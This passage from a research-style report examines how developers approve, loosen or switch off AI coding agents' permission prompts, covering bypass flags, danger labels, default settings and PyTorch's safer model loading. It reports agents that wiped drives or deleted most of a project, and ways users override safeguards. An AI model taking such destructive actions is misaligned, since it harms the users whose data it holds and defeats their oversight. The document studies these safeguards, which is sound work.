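This doesn't prove that knowing about incidents makes people careless, because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also see more prompts. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had been recruited, the odds were still 2.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). The wide interval means the size of the difference is very uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

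The adjustment left out other differences between the groups. For example, developers who give agents more freedom are likely to run into more problems, and they also tend to review actions less closely. Careless approval may also lead to incidents, rather than result from them. The survey collected all its answers at one time, so it can't show whether the incidents or the careless approval came first.

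Candour could also contribute to the association, because people willing to admit that agents have put passwords into their code may be more willing to admit approving things unread. Some respondents may also tick more boxes than others. The researchers found the same association after removing the 12 people who gave an identical answer for all seven types of action, which makes careless answering a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out candour.

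For the same reasons, the survey can't show that awareness has no benefit. If the developers who know about incidents are mostly those who delegate heavily, they might have been even less careful without that knowledge. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious. The survey does show that general knowledge of the risk isn't enough to make most developers examine every type of request. Similarly, in the study of vulnerable phone apps, most developers left the flaw in place after researchers told them about it.

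A failure that developers see for themselves may have a stronger effect, but perhaps a short one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code visibly failed, and in others it contained a hidden defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. When a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a developer who has just stopped a bad command may go back to skimming approval prompts after a few good commands.

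### How far to trust self-reports

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 developers said they read requests carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command. Both results could be accurate, because they come from different people and a person can read a command carefully without understanding it. But people also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. The survey's own answers suggest this, since 70.1% of the same developers said in answer to another question that they pay close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read the requests carefully.

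Dissanayake and colleagues could compare what people said with what they did, although they tested code review rather than approval prompts. Participants missed the hidden defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43 (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Most had done some checking, but it was often general, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task. Those who had checked could honestly have told a survey that they reviewed the code.

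Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. Participants gave higher ratings on tasks where they had spent longer than usual, and they caught more defects on those tasks. But people who generally claimed to be thorough didn't necessarily check more than people who didn't.

If the same is true of approval prompts, some of the survey answers are more reliable than others. People differ in what they consider careful, so the 47.7% for "I read requests carefully" is a poor estimate of how many developers would notice a dangerous command. "I have become less careful" and "I look harder at deletions" are more believable because they compare a person's behaviour with their own at another time or on another request. The reported decline in care also fits the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. However,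 developers who look harder at deletions may still not check them carefully enough.

Developers' admissions of carelessness are probably more reliable than their claims of care, since few people would exaggerate their carelessness to a researcher. The figures for developers who say they approve by default (20.6%) and who say they often approve some type of action without close review (64%) are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Neither figure measures how many dangerous commands developers approve. To measure that, researchers would have to plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests in developers' own projects over several weeks, and count how many of them the developers approve and how many safe requests they refuse.

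## How developers switch prompts off, and whether danger labels stop them

Developers who are tired of approval prompts can turn most of them off. Toolmakers often give the most drastic way to do this an alarming name, or show a warning first. Anthropic has published figures on how many of its users switch prompts off, but there is much less evidence on whether the names and warnings deter anyone.

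### From one approval to none

In Claude Code's Manual mode, developers can approve an action once or, in Anthropic's words, "allow it from then on", which saves an allow rule. UpGuard (2026), a security company, points out that this rule has to cover commands similar to the one on the screen, not only identical ones. Claude Code may therefore propose a rule for fetching any web address when the developer only meant to approve one download. Developers can accept a very broad rule because it is convenient, without ever deciding to trust the agent that far.

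*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from Codex. ("YOLO", or "you only live once", is developers' nickname for running an agent without approvals.) The user wants to replace one word in a file outside the project. The prompt shows a chain of shell commands, and the user chooses the option that turns off future prompts for `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file.

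A rule that allows every Python command permits even more, because a Python program can delete files, send them elsewhere or start other programs. A developer with that rule is close to bypass mode, even though the status bar still shows "manual mode on".

Bypass mode leaves some safeguards in place. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code still asks before deleting a few critical folders, such as the user's home directory, and before any action covered by an "ask" rule the developer has written. "Deny" rules also keep working, so a developer could turn off the prompts and still block the most dangerous commands. Few seem to do this. UpGuard found deny rules in only 1.1% of the settings files it examined.

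Not everyone takes these steps in order. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues sometimes goes straight to bypass mode. Others give blanket permission but keep credentials or particular commands off limits, and 22.4% of the 107 survey respondents refuse to give blanket permission.

Developers who want fewer prompts could use a sandbox instead of bypass mode, but that takes more work. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. It describes bypass mode as needing no maintenance but offering no protection.

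### How many Claude Code users have done it

Anthropic's post announcing auto mode as the default includes figures from June 2026. The figures have different denominators, some of which are unclear.

| Share | What it counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | Manually created an allow rule for shell commands | Active command-line users |
| 5% | Allow any shell command | Unclear: active command-line users or only those with a rule |
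| 43% | Allow any program in a language such as Python | Unclear, as above |
| 62% | Have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | "Users", not defined further |
| 25% | Start in bypass mode | Interactive sessions |

The 5% and 43% in the two unclear rows could be shares of all active command-line users or only of those with rules. On the first reading, 48% of active command-line users have a broad rule, which is almost everyone who wrote a rule. On the second, only about 24% do. The first reading fits better, since 5% and 43% add up to nearly the 49.5% who have any rule.

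For a rough check, UpGuard published an analysis in January 2026 of 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public GitHub repositories. It found rules allowing any Python program in 14.5% of the files, any Node.js program in 14.4% and a new shell in 2.6%. Even with no overlap, these would total only 31.5% of files. That is far below "almost everyone", but it doesn't rule out the first reading, because each file belongs to a project, and someone with ten projects needs a broad rule in only one of them to count in Anthropic's figure. Anthropic's count is also five months later and may include more languages.

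UpGuard also found that 22.2% of the files let Claude Code delete files without asking, 21.3% let it exchange data with any web address through the program `curl`, and 19.7% let it publish code to a shared repository. UpGuard concludes that many developers put convenience before security. However, it is unclear from the files how many of these developers were working in a disposable container. The sample is also unusual, because developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories, and those who published them may be less careful than most.

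The 62% includes both developers who once stopped the prompts for `npm test` and developers who haven't seen a prompt in months. Anthropic doesn't say how many belong to each group or over what period it counted them, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people have used bypass mode.

The 25% figure covers only bypass mode, but it is a share of sessions, not developers. If ten of 100 developers always used bypass mode and started 30 sessions a week each, while the other 90 never used it and started ten each, bypass mode would account for 300 of 1,200 sessions, or 25%, although only one developer in ten used it. The real split could be quite different. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the bypass-mode sessions ran in containers, where it recommends using the mode.

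All these figures predate August 2026, when auto mode began to replace Manual mode as the default for many users. Some developers who used bypass mode only to avoid the prompts may have stopped using it since then.

The evidence on other agents comes mainly from surveys. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of the 203 developers said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 53% said they restricted what their agents could access. Since developers could do both, between 0% and 37% may have had neither protection. That share could be higher if respondents overstated their precautions, as people usually do.

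### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as trust building steadily. It adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to set up the tool as they wanted it. Selection may also contribute to the rise. Everyone in this comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so those with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day or more. People who use an agent that heavily may have been readier to do without prompts from the start, so the study shows that heavy users approve fewer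 actions manually, but not how much any one developer changes.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, and now let it work while they watch and step in when something goes wrong.

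Developers who switch prompts off may instead supervise the agent by watching it and interrupting, so a switched-off prompt isn't necessarily a loss of oversight. But interruptions could become more common without people paying more attention, because a developer who approves each step can object by refusing one, while a developer without prompts has to interrupt. The reasons people gave for interrupting also weren't mainly about danger. Claude classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or a correction, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a harmful command wasn't among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have done that.

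Interrupting an agent works well when it is gradually going wrong. It is a poor substitute for a prompt before a deletion, which can finish before anyone has read the command. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, but one attraction of turning prompts off is being able to walk away.

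### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports cover 13 agents, and 205 of the reports come from GitHub's issue trackers, where users report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm by the agent, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it caused harm.

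Automatic approval was a contributing cause in 80 of the 290 reports (28%). Uninformative approval prompts, which show a command but not its effects, as in the Makefile example, contributed in 31 (11%). Six reports involved both causes, so 105 involved at least one.

Some of the harm was severe. Agents wiped whole drives and destroyed personal documents, and in 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the victim couldn't fully recover the data. In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a sensible reason to turn the protection off, but needed it off for only that one job.

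Comparing the 28% with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode does not show that automatic approval adds little risk. The reports cover many tools over two years, and some describe a design flaw rather than a session. Accidents also become public only if someone writes about them, and people who had turned off the prompts might be too embarrassed to do so, or might be more likely to because their story is more dramatic. Estimating the risk would require knowing how many sessions of each kind ended without harm.

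The reports don't show that prompts would have prevented the 80 cases either. The researchers found that the model's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports and faults in the surrounding software to 218, and many reports had several causes. A prompt also helps only if the developer refuses the command, and few of Anthropic's testers did so when they saw a dangerous one.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. Anthropic similarly says that its customer Gusto adopted auto mode to end the permission fatigue that was pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks. These accounts make it credible that prompts cause some people to turn them off, but accident reports and a customer's story can't show how many do.

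### Names meant to alarm

The best-known way to turn on Claude Code's bypass mode is to type the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` when starting the program. The equivalent flag in Codex, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, removes the sandbox as well as the approval prompts. OpenAI's documentation lists it under "Dangerous full access".

Both makers also offer less alarming names for the same thing. OpenAI's *Command line options* lists `--yolo` as an alternative to Codex's long flag. Anthropic's documentation says developers can get the same effect in Claude Code by selecting the "bypassPermissions" mode, whose name omits the word "dangerously". Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists a `/yolo` command for its editor, VS Code. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026), which explains how administrators can forbid the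 mode, notes that people know it as "yolo mode".

AI libraries use similar names. Some models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, come with their own Python code, and the company's Transformers library runs that code only if the developer turns on `trust_remote_code`. In LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, `allow_dangerous_deserialization` lets developers load saved data through pickle, the Python module behind PyTorch's problem with untrusted model files.

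Developers who see the word "dangerous" know to be careful, but not what to be careful about. "Trust remote code" is a little better because it identifies the judgement they have to make, though a beginner may not realise that the code will run on their own machine with access to their files. Georgiev and colleagues advise describing an option by its consequences, as in "Anyone can impersonate the server", and neither label goes that far.

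Programming languages have used such names for much longer. In Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, the keyword `unsafe` marks a block of code in which the programmer may do a few things the compiler can't verify, such as reading memory through an unchecked address. The code may be correct, but the programmer has to make sure of it. Most of the compiler's checks still apply inside the block, and the rest of the program is unaffected. Claude Code's flag has a similar-sounding label but covers much more risk, because it removes nearly all prompts for a whole session.

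A name like this might put people off using the option. It might also help others find the option later, or make it easier to blame the developer if something goes wrong.

### Finding the option later

A distinctive name lets a reviewer search a large project for every place where someone gave up a protection. This works even if the developer who typed the name wasn't deterred by it or didn't notice it.

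An open-source checker by 777genius does such a search for Claude Code. One of its rules flags any settings file in a shared repository that makes bypass mode the default, on the grounds that this affects the whole team and is hard to notice later. The checker looks for the exact value "bypassPermissions", which contains no alarming word. A program can search for any name that is unique and stable, so adding "dangerously" wouldn't help it. The word may help a person skimming a list of changes, who might miss a dull name.

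The example also shows the limits of searching. Current versions of Claude Code ignore bypass mode in a project's shared settings, so the rule catches a setting that no longer works there. Reviewers can't find a flag typed in a terminal or a setting in the developer's home folder by searching the repository. Library options and Rust's `unsafe` keyword are easier to track because they stay in the source code, but a program can depend on a library full of `unsafe` blocks without containing the word.

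Such names certainly make searching possible, but it is much less clear how often teams search for them and what they do when they find one.

### Shifting blame

One explicit purpose of the dialog for Claude Code's bypass mode is to make developers accept responsibility before they continue. A flag with "dangerously" in its name serves a similar purpose without a dialog. In both cases, the maker can point out after an accident that the user was warned.

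That may be fair when an expert deliberately runs an agent on a machine that holds nothing valuable. It is less convincing when the maker's prompts were so frequent that hardly anyone could work with them. Zhong and colleagues classify automatic approval as the user's part in an accident, but they discuss it under the heading "The Overwhelmed Reviewer" and argue that poor prompts lead to it, so the same decision can count as the user's mistake or as the result of bad design.

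A developer's acceptance of the risk also settles little for other people, such as the customers of a company whose production database an agent deletes, who never agreed to it. There doesn't seem to be any research on whether people blame developers more when an option had a frightening name, or on whether companies that use such names put less effort into fixing the prompts. The wording of the dialog is evidence that Anthropic wants users to take responsibility, but it doesn't show that users behave more carefully once they have.

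### Disclaimers, acknowledgements and required reasons

Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which runs image generators, prints a notice when a developer loads a generator with its safety filter off, but doesn't require the developer to do anything in response. The notice reminds the developer to follow the model's licence and not to show unfiltered results in public services, and recommends keeping the filter on for anything the public can use.

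The notice is specific, and it separates private experiments from public products, the distinction that matters most for this filter. But it appears after the developer has changed the code, and again every time the program loads the model, so habituation is likely. It also appears among other startup messages, in the kind of crowded terminal where the developers in Cologne didn't want to read long warnings. Once the application is running on a server, perhaps nobody sees the notice.

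Instructions for removing a safeguard can include a disclaimer, as in the fast.ai post about removing an image filter. By contrast, most of the older forum answers about certificate checks didn't mention any danger. The fast.ai post is only one example, and it doesn't show whether readers kept to its conditions.

VS Code displays a dialog that takes at least a click to acknowledge the first time someone chooses "Bypass Approvals" or "Autopilot", two settings that skip manual approval. In a Visual Studio Magazine (2026) test of Autopilot, then a preview feature, the dialog appeared even after the feature had been enabled in the settings. Microsoft's explanation is more informative than the word "dangerously" alone because it mentions "potentially destructive actions" and gives file edits, terminal commands and calls to external tools as examples.

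Showing the dialog only once avoids habituation, but a single decision can then last for years. Someone who accepts while trying out an agent on a toy project gets no reminder when they later use it on their employer's code. In Claude Code, scripted runs don't show the dialog at all, although Anthropic blocks background sessions in bypass mode until the developer has accepted the dialog in an interactive session. The dialog also takes little time compared with the approvals it replaces. If reading it takes 20 seconds and each approval takes two, a developer has made up the time after ten skipped prompts.

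Anthropic and Microsoft could easily count how many people back out at these dialogs and how many of those return within a week, but neither seems to have published the numbers.

Requiring developers to give a reason adds more effort and leaves a record. GitHub's push protection blocks developers from uploading code that contains a recognisable secret, such as a password or access key. In many cases they can continue after choosing a reason: the secret is only for tests, it is a false positive, or they will fix it later. This is probably the most familiar case of developers having to justify overriding a protection, though it isn't an AI safeguard.

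Requiring a reason could make people reconsider, and might deter someone who would have to lie where colleagues can see it. A laboratory study of email warnings that Busse and colleagues describe gives this some support, because people habituated less to the warnings when they knew others could read their answers. But choosing from a short list takes little more thought than clicking "OK", and a developer in a hurry may pick whichever reason causes the least trouble.

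GitHub gives organisations counts of their own blocks, overrides and override reasons. Published figures covering many organisations are hard to find, and counts alone wouldn't show whether the reasons were true. If 40% of overrides were marked "false positive", the detector could be poor or developers could be lying. A researcher could tell which by checking whether the secrets marked as false positives were real keys. Secrets are unusually well suited to such a study because a researcher can test whether a key works, whereas it is hard to check whether a developer had a good reason to turn off an agent's prompts.

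### Whether the labels deter anyone

No known randomised test has examined a danger label or disclaimer on an AI safeguard. The closest experiment, Yan's study of a simulated assistant, compared ways of giving permission. Some people wrote rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting files. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, those rules blocked fewer of the actions that went too far than approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer did. For most rules, people had chosen "ask", which only postponed the decision until a prompt appeared.

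The remaining evidence is indirect and suggests that danger labels have a small effect. When Chrome's designers rewrote the text of the certificate warning without changing its layout, adherence rose by about one percentage point. A flag's name is also only text, and a developer who has copied it from a colleague or saved it in a shortcut may not read it again. Model pages on Hugging Face often include `trust_remote_code` in their sample code, so developers can paste the label with the rest of the code.

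Labels may also fail because many developers are already concerned about the risks. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 62% of developers were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. Those with greater concerns were somewhat more likely to take privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from what they typed, but none of the 80 comparisons between concerns and safeguards showed a link. The survey can't establish cause, and a warning shown at the moment of decision may affect behavior more than general worry does.

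Some developers treat the danger as part of the appeal. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, a talk to Claude Code enthusiasts, Willison first argued that people should always use the "dangerously" flag and then that they never should. Only the first slide got a cheer. Willison also called the flag's name "a bit of a mouthful" and used "YOLO mode" for the rest of the talk. Most of the audience had presumably already made up their minds, and developers put off by the label were less likely to attend, so the anecdote mainly describes people it had already failed to deter.

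Anthropic's finding that 25% of sessions start in bypass mode has the same weakness as evidence against labels, because it doesn't include any developers who saw a different name. If 35% of sessions would have started that way under a neutral name, the word "dangerously" prevented more than a quarter of them. But the share might have been 25% under any name, in which case the word had no effect.

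A label can also work without reducing the use of bypass mode. Anthropic says that developers should not skip permissions outside isolated environments. A developer who sets up a container and then uses bypass mode there every day has followed that advice, but still adds to the count of bypass sessions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, so many developers seem to take isolation into account.

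Comparing developers who use the "dangerously" flag with those who select the plainly named mode wouldn't be good evidence of whether the label deters people, because developers choose between the two themselves. Those who save the mode in their settings are probably heavier users than those who type the flag once to try it.

A toolmaker could test whether danger labels deter developers by randomly assigning new users to different names for the same option, or to dialogs with and without a description of the consequences. The test wouldn't have to be large. If 25% of one group used bypass mode and 22% of the other did, about 3,100 developers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Google's browser experiments used far more people. The test would have to run for at least a month to include people who back out at first and return later.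 It would also have to record whether the agent was running in a container, because a name that moved developers into containers would be a success even if just as many of them turned off the prompts.

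## What defaults, required permission and locks do

Only developers who are already looking for an option see its danger label, whereas a default also applies to developers who never look. Toolmakers can go further by making developers ask permission to change a setting, or by locking it so that they can't change it.

### Why people keep defaults

People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they read it as advice from whoever chose it, or because changing it feels like giving up something they already have. Many never notice that they had a choice. A developer who installs Codex and starts work gets a sandbox without having considered whether to use one.

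*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes a study in which 82% of participants chose to donate their organs when donating was the default, and 42% when not donating was. When participants had to choose without a default, 79% agreed to donate. Nearly all of the 40-point gap therefore came from the default "no", which lowered the rate by 37 points. A safeguard that ships switched off may likewise stay off among developers who would have chosen it if asked.

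Developers are more likely to change a default when it gets in the way of their task. Oltrogge and colleagues found that Android developers customised network settings much more often once the default blocked unencrypted connections. Manual mode was Claude Code's default until August 2026, yet a quarter of interactive sessions in June 2026 started in bypass mode.

### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 data sets covering 73,675 people. Each data set compared an opt-out choice, where people got an option unless they declined it, with an opt-in choice, where they had to ask for it. The average effect was a difference of 0.68 standard deviations between the two groups (*d* = 0.68). The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ. In the 38 data sets with a yes-or-no choice, the opt-out version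 raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

Results varied far more than chance would explain. The default had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction in 46 of the 58 data sets, no significant effect in ten, and backfired in two. To find out why, two trained coders rated how far each default seemed to recommend an option, save effort or represent the status quo. Defaults that seemed to recommend an option or represent the status quo had larger effects, while saving effort made no detectable difference.

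That would be evidence against friction, but Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that the ratings were rough and that few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Real policies differ widely in how hard they make it. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

Researchers are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, which can inflate an average. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. Adjusting for the apparently missing studies raised the estimate to 0.80, though they advise caution because the results varied so much.

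The evidence for nudges in general has held up less well. A nudge, such as a default, changes how a choice is presented without removing any option. Mertens and colleagues (2022) averaged 447 measured effects and got *d* = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data, correcting for unpublished results, in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*.

| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction |
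|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Defaults and changes in the effort an option takes both belong to the "structure" group. For that group, the corrected data fitted "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the estimated average effect was 0.23, and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. The "information" group is the closest to warnings, and the evidence was strongly against an average effect for it. Most of the interventions in that group were not security warnings, which the browser experiments tested directly.

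Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, drew a similar conclusion from the same data. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached the conclusion in their title after adjusting for publication bias. Bartoš worked on that paper and the one by Maier and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

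Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the near-zero average. The corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the measured effects are positive, a curve centred near zero requires many unpublished negative results. The data would fit equally well if most nudges did little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. Replication Index adds that even under the original models, the positive effects average between 0.26 and 0.44.

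The point about the bell curve is a good one, but the average of the positive effects is less useful than it sounds. The positive half of any bell curve has a positive average, and for a curve with a centre of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly what one of the models gives, that average is about 0.4. A toolmaker doesn't know in advance whether a new default will have a positive effect.

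Maier and colleagues didn't analyse defaults separately, so the dispute leaves the figure of 0.68 in doubt without providing a replacement. The safest reading is that defaults usually change what people do, but the average doesn't reliably predict by how much. The 27 points also come from decisions people rarely make, such as organ donation. A developer encounters a coding tool's default every working day and so has many more chances to become annoyed by it.

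### Safe defaults in cryptography libraries

*Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on 256 Python developers. Each developer received one of five encryption libraries and wrote short programs to create keys, encrypt text or check a certificate. Three of the libraries, cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl, are designed to be easy to use and make many technical choices automatically. PyCrypto and M2Crypto leave more of these choices to the developer.

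PyCrypto's default encryption mode was insecure, and some participants got it because they hadn't specified another. Others chose badly when the library required them to choose. Eleven picked DES, an outdated algorithm, and nine of them mentioned blog or forum posts that contained insecure code.

The simpler libraries did much better. In the basic encryption tasks, the odds that a working program was also secure were about 11 times as high with PyNaCl as with PyCrypto, 19 times as high with cryptography.io and 25 times as high with Keyczar.

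Keyczar's result applies only to programs that worked. Participants assigned Keyczar were given 91 tasks in total and produced 23 working programs, 18 of which were secure. They complained bitterly about the documentation, which one called "awful". People assigned Keyczar or M2Crypto were about half as likely to get through the tasks as people assigned PyCrypto. Outside an experiment, a developer in that position could switch to a different library and lose the protection of the safe defaults.

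Safe defaults also helped only with the tasks they covered. The simple part of cryptography.io handled basic encryption, but most of the harder tasks required a lower-level part with more choices, and the code developers wrote with it was less secure. PyNaCl and Keyczar had no built-in way to store a key securely, so developers had to improvise one. 22% of the programs for checking a certificate worked, and none of those was secure.

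In 78 of 396 working programs (19.7%), the developer believed the code was secure when it wasn't. Acar and colleagues found no significant difference between libraries in how often this happened, so they had no evidence that simpler libraries prevent or cause false confidence.

The experiment compared whole libraries, which differed in features and documentation as well as defaults, so its results don't isolate the effect of the defaults. Good documentation and examples seemed to matter most for getting a program to work, while having fewer choices seemed to matter more for making it secure. A toolmaker probably needs both, because developers who can't get the safe version working will look elsewhere for code.

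### PyTorch's change to loading model files

In January 2025, PyTorch 2.6 made a restricted way of loading model files the default, replacing one that developers had relied on for years. The restricted method had been available since version 1.13, in 2022, and PyTorch had warned developers about the change since version 2.4. PyTorch called the change an important security improvement and acknowledged that it would break compatibility with existing code.

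In the announcement, mikaylagawarecki wrote that ordinary files of model weights should load as before, but developers must first approve NumPy arrays and special data types. Files that hold an entire saved model object fail to load, and mikaylagawarecki told developers to turn the check off for these. The announcement also mentioned a tool that finds every place in a developer's code that relied on the default.

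The error message explains how to bypass the check, then how to keep it and approve only the item that caused the failure. Its opening lines tell developers to use either remedy only if they trust the file's source. ahmetozer27 pasted a copy of the message, in which the item was a NumPy number type, into a proposed code change, *Fix torch checkpoint loading*. The change would turn the check off. That may have been harmless if the file came from ahmetozer27's own training run, but the message also included the narrower remedy.

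Nobody seems to have measured how many developers restored the old behaviour, and the closest evidence is about how many had a reason to. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 of the most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only in the old pickle format. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model wouldn't load under the new default. Those repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in one month.

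The 15.4% is a share of repositories and doesn't show what their users did. Some may have approved the missing types, and others may have stayed on an older version of PyTorch. Many never had to decide, because the maintainers of the library they used had already turned off the check. Kellas and colleagues report that maintainers did this to keep models working, under pressure from users. For example, a developer who loads a model through the normal function in flair, a library for analysing text, gets no error and may not know that PyTorch has a check.

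Counting the code that explicitly turns off the check, before and after PyTorch 2.6, would give a rough measure of how often developers reversed the change. The count would miss developers who kept an old version and include people who load only files they made themselves. In a related study, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged and found 3,757 of them in use across more than 5,000 repositories. Developers frequently bypassed security options or relied on permissive defaults, and none of the recurring code patterns checked where a model came from. The study covered several kinds of flaw, so its results don't isolate the PyTorch change.

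The less a default interferes with harmless work, the less reason developers should have to reverse it. Kellas and colleagues built a loader that analyzes each library's code to work out what its models legitimately need. In a test, it stopped all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones.

A change in file formats may do more. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Kellas and colleagues had found them in about 45% of popular repositories of all ages in March 2025. The samples differ too much to show a trend, but developers who mainly use new models should rarely see PyTorch's error.

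Safe settings can also make people too trusting. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues studied tools that advertise secure loading in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), including Keras, a machine-learning library with a "safe mode" that is on by default. They found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run arbitrary code. In their survey, practitioners tended to trust settings with reassuring names. Reading a default as advice can thus lead people to keep a safeguard on, but also discourage them from checking the file's source.

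### Claude Code's change of default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It also stopped charging these users for the extra computation that automated review uses, which removed one reason to switch back.

What happened to a user depended on what they had set before:

| User's situation | What changed |
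|---|---|
| Had never set a default mode | A notice, then auto mode in new sessions |
| Had set a different default | Possibly a one-time prompt offering the switch |
| Had a pinned default, or a Team administrator had set one | Nothing |
| On an Enterprise plan, or using Claude through the API or a cloud partner | Auto mode stayed optional for the time being |

Some people who had never set a default preferred Manual mode. They had no reason to select it because it was already the default, so their settings looked the same as those of people who had never thought about it. To keep approving actions themselves, they had to notice the change and switch back. Switching takes one keyboard shortcut, so inattention and trust in Anthropic's recommendation are more likely than effort to keep people in auto mode.

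The new default also restores a check that many users had given up by loosening their permissions. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to let any code run, such as a rule allowing every Python command. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the developer leaves auto mode.

Anthropic planned to extend the default to Enterprise, API and cloud customers within about a month. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for the Pro, Max and Team plans. It said Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organisations, but gave no date.

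Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many people stayed in auto mode, went back to Manual mode or moved to bypass mode after the change. The figures in its announcement describe earlier adopters. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Anthropic reports that adopters on Team and Enterprise plans produced about 25% more pull requests, but those users or their employers had chosen auto mode and may already have differed from other users.

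Because the release was staggered, Anthropic could estimate the new default's effect by comparing the change in bypass mode use among Team users, who got the default in August, with the change among Enterprise users, who didn't. If use fell by eight percentage points among Team users and two among Enterprise users, about six points could reasonably be due to the default, provided that the two groups had been following similar trends. Comparing only June with September could mislead, because habits were already changing. Before the switch, the share of command-line users with an allow rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

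### Content filters and permission to weaken them

Microsoft turns on content filters for its hosted models by default, while Google's adjustable filters for Gemini are off by default. Google says it leaves them off because its recent models are safe enough without them, which also gives developers a reason not to turn them on.

If defaults work here as they do elsewhere, many more Microsoft customers than Gemini developers will have a filter running. The Microsoft customers' users may not see less harmful material, though, because the models also differ in what they refuse to produce.

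Microsoft's customers need approval to turn filters off, but they can change the severity thresholds without it. Applying for approval takes more effort than clicking through a dialog, and Microsoft can refuse. Applicants also have to explain what they need, which may deter those who have no good reason. Microsoft doesn't seem to publish how many customers apply, how many it turns down or how many give up, so the effect of the requirement is unknown.

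Permission is a much weaker safeguard when developers can grant it to themselves. For example, nobody reviews a developer's decision to turn on `trust_remote_code` in the Transformers library. For *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) read about 600 developer discussions of this and similar settings and found persistent confusion about what running remote code involves. The permission can also outlast the reasons for it. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over a trusted author's account and adds malicious code to a popular model. A developer who approved the model months earlier may then run the new code without making a new decision.

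### What official guidance recommends

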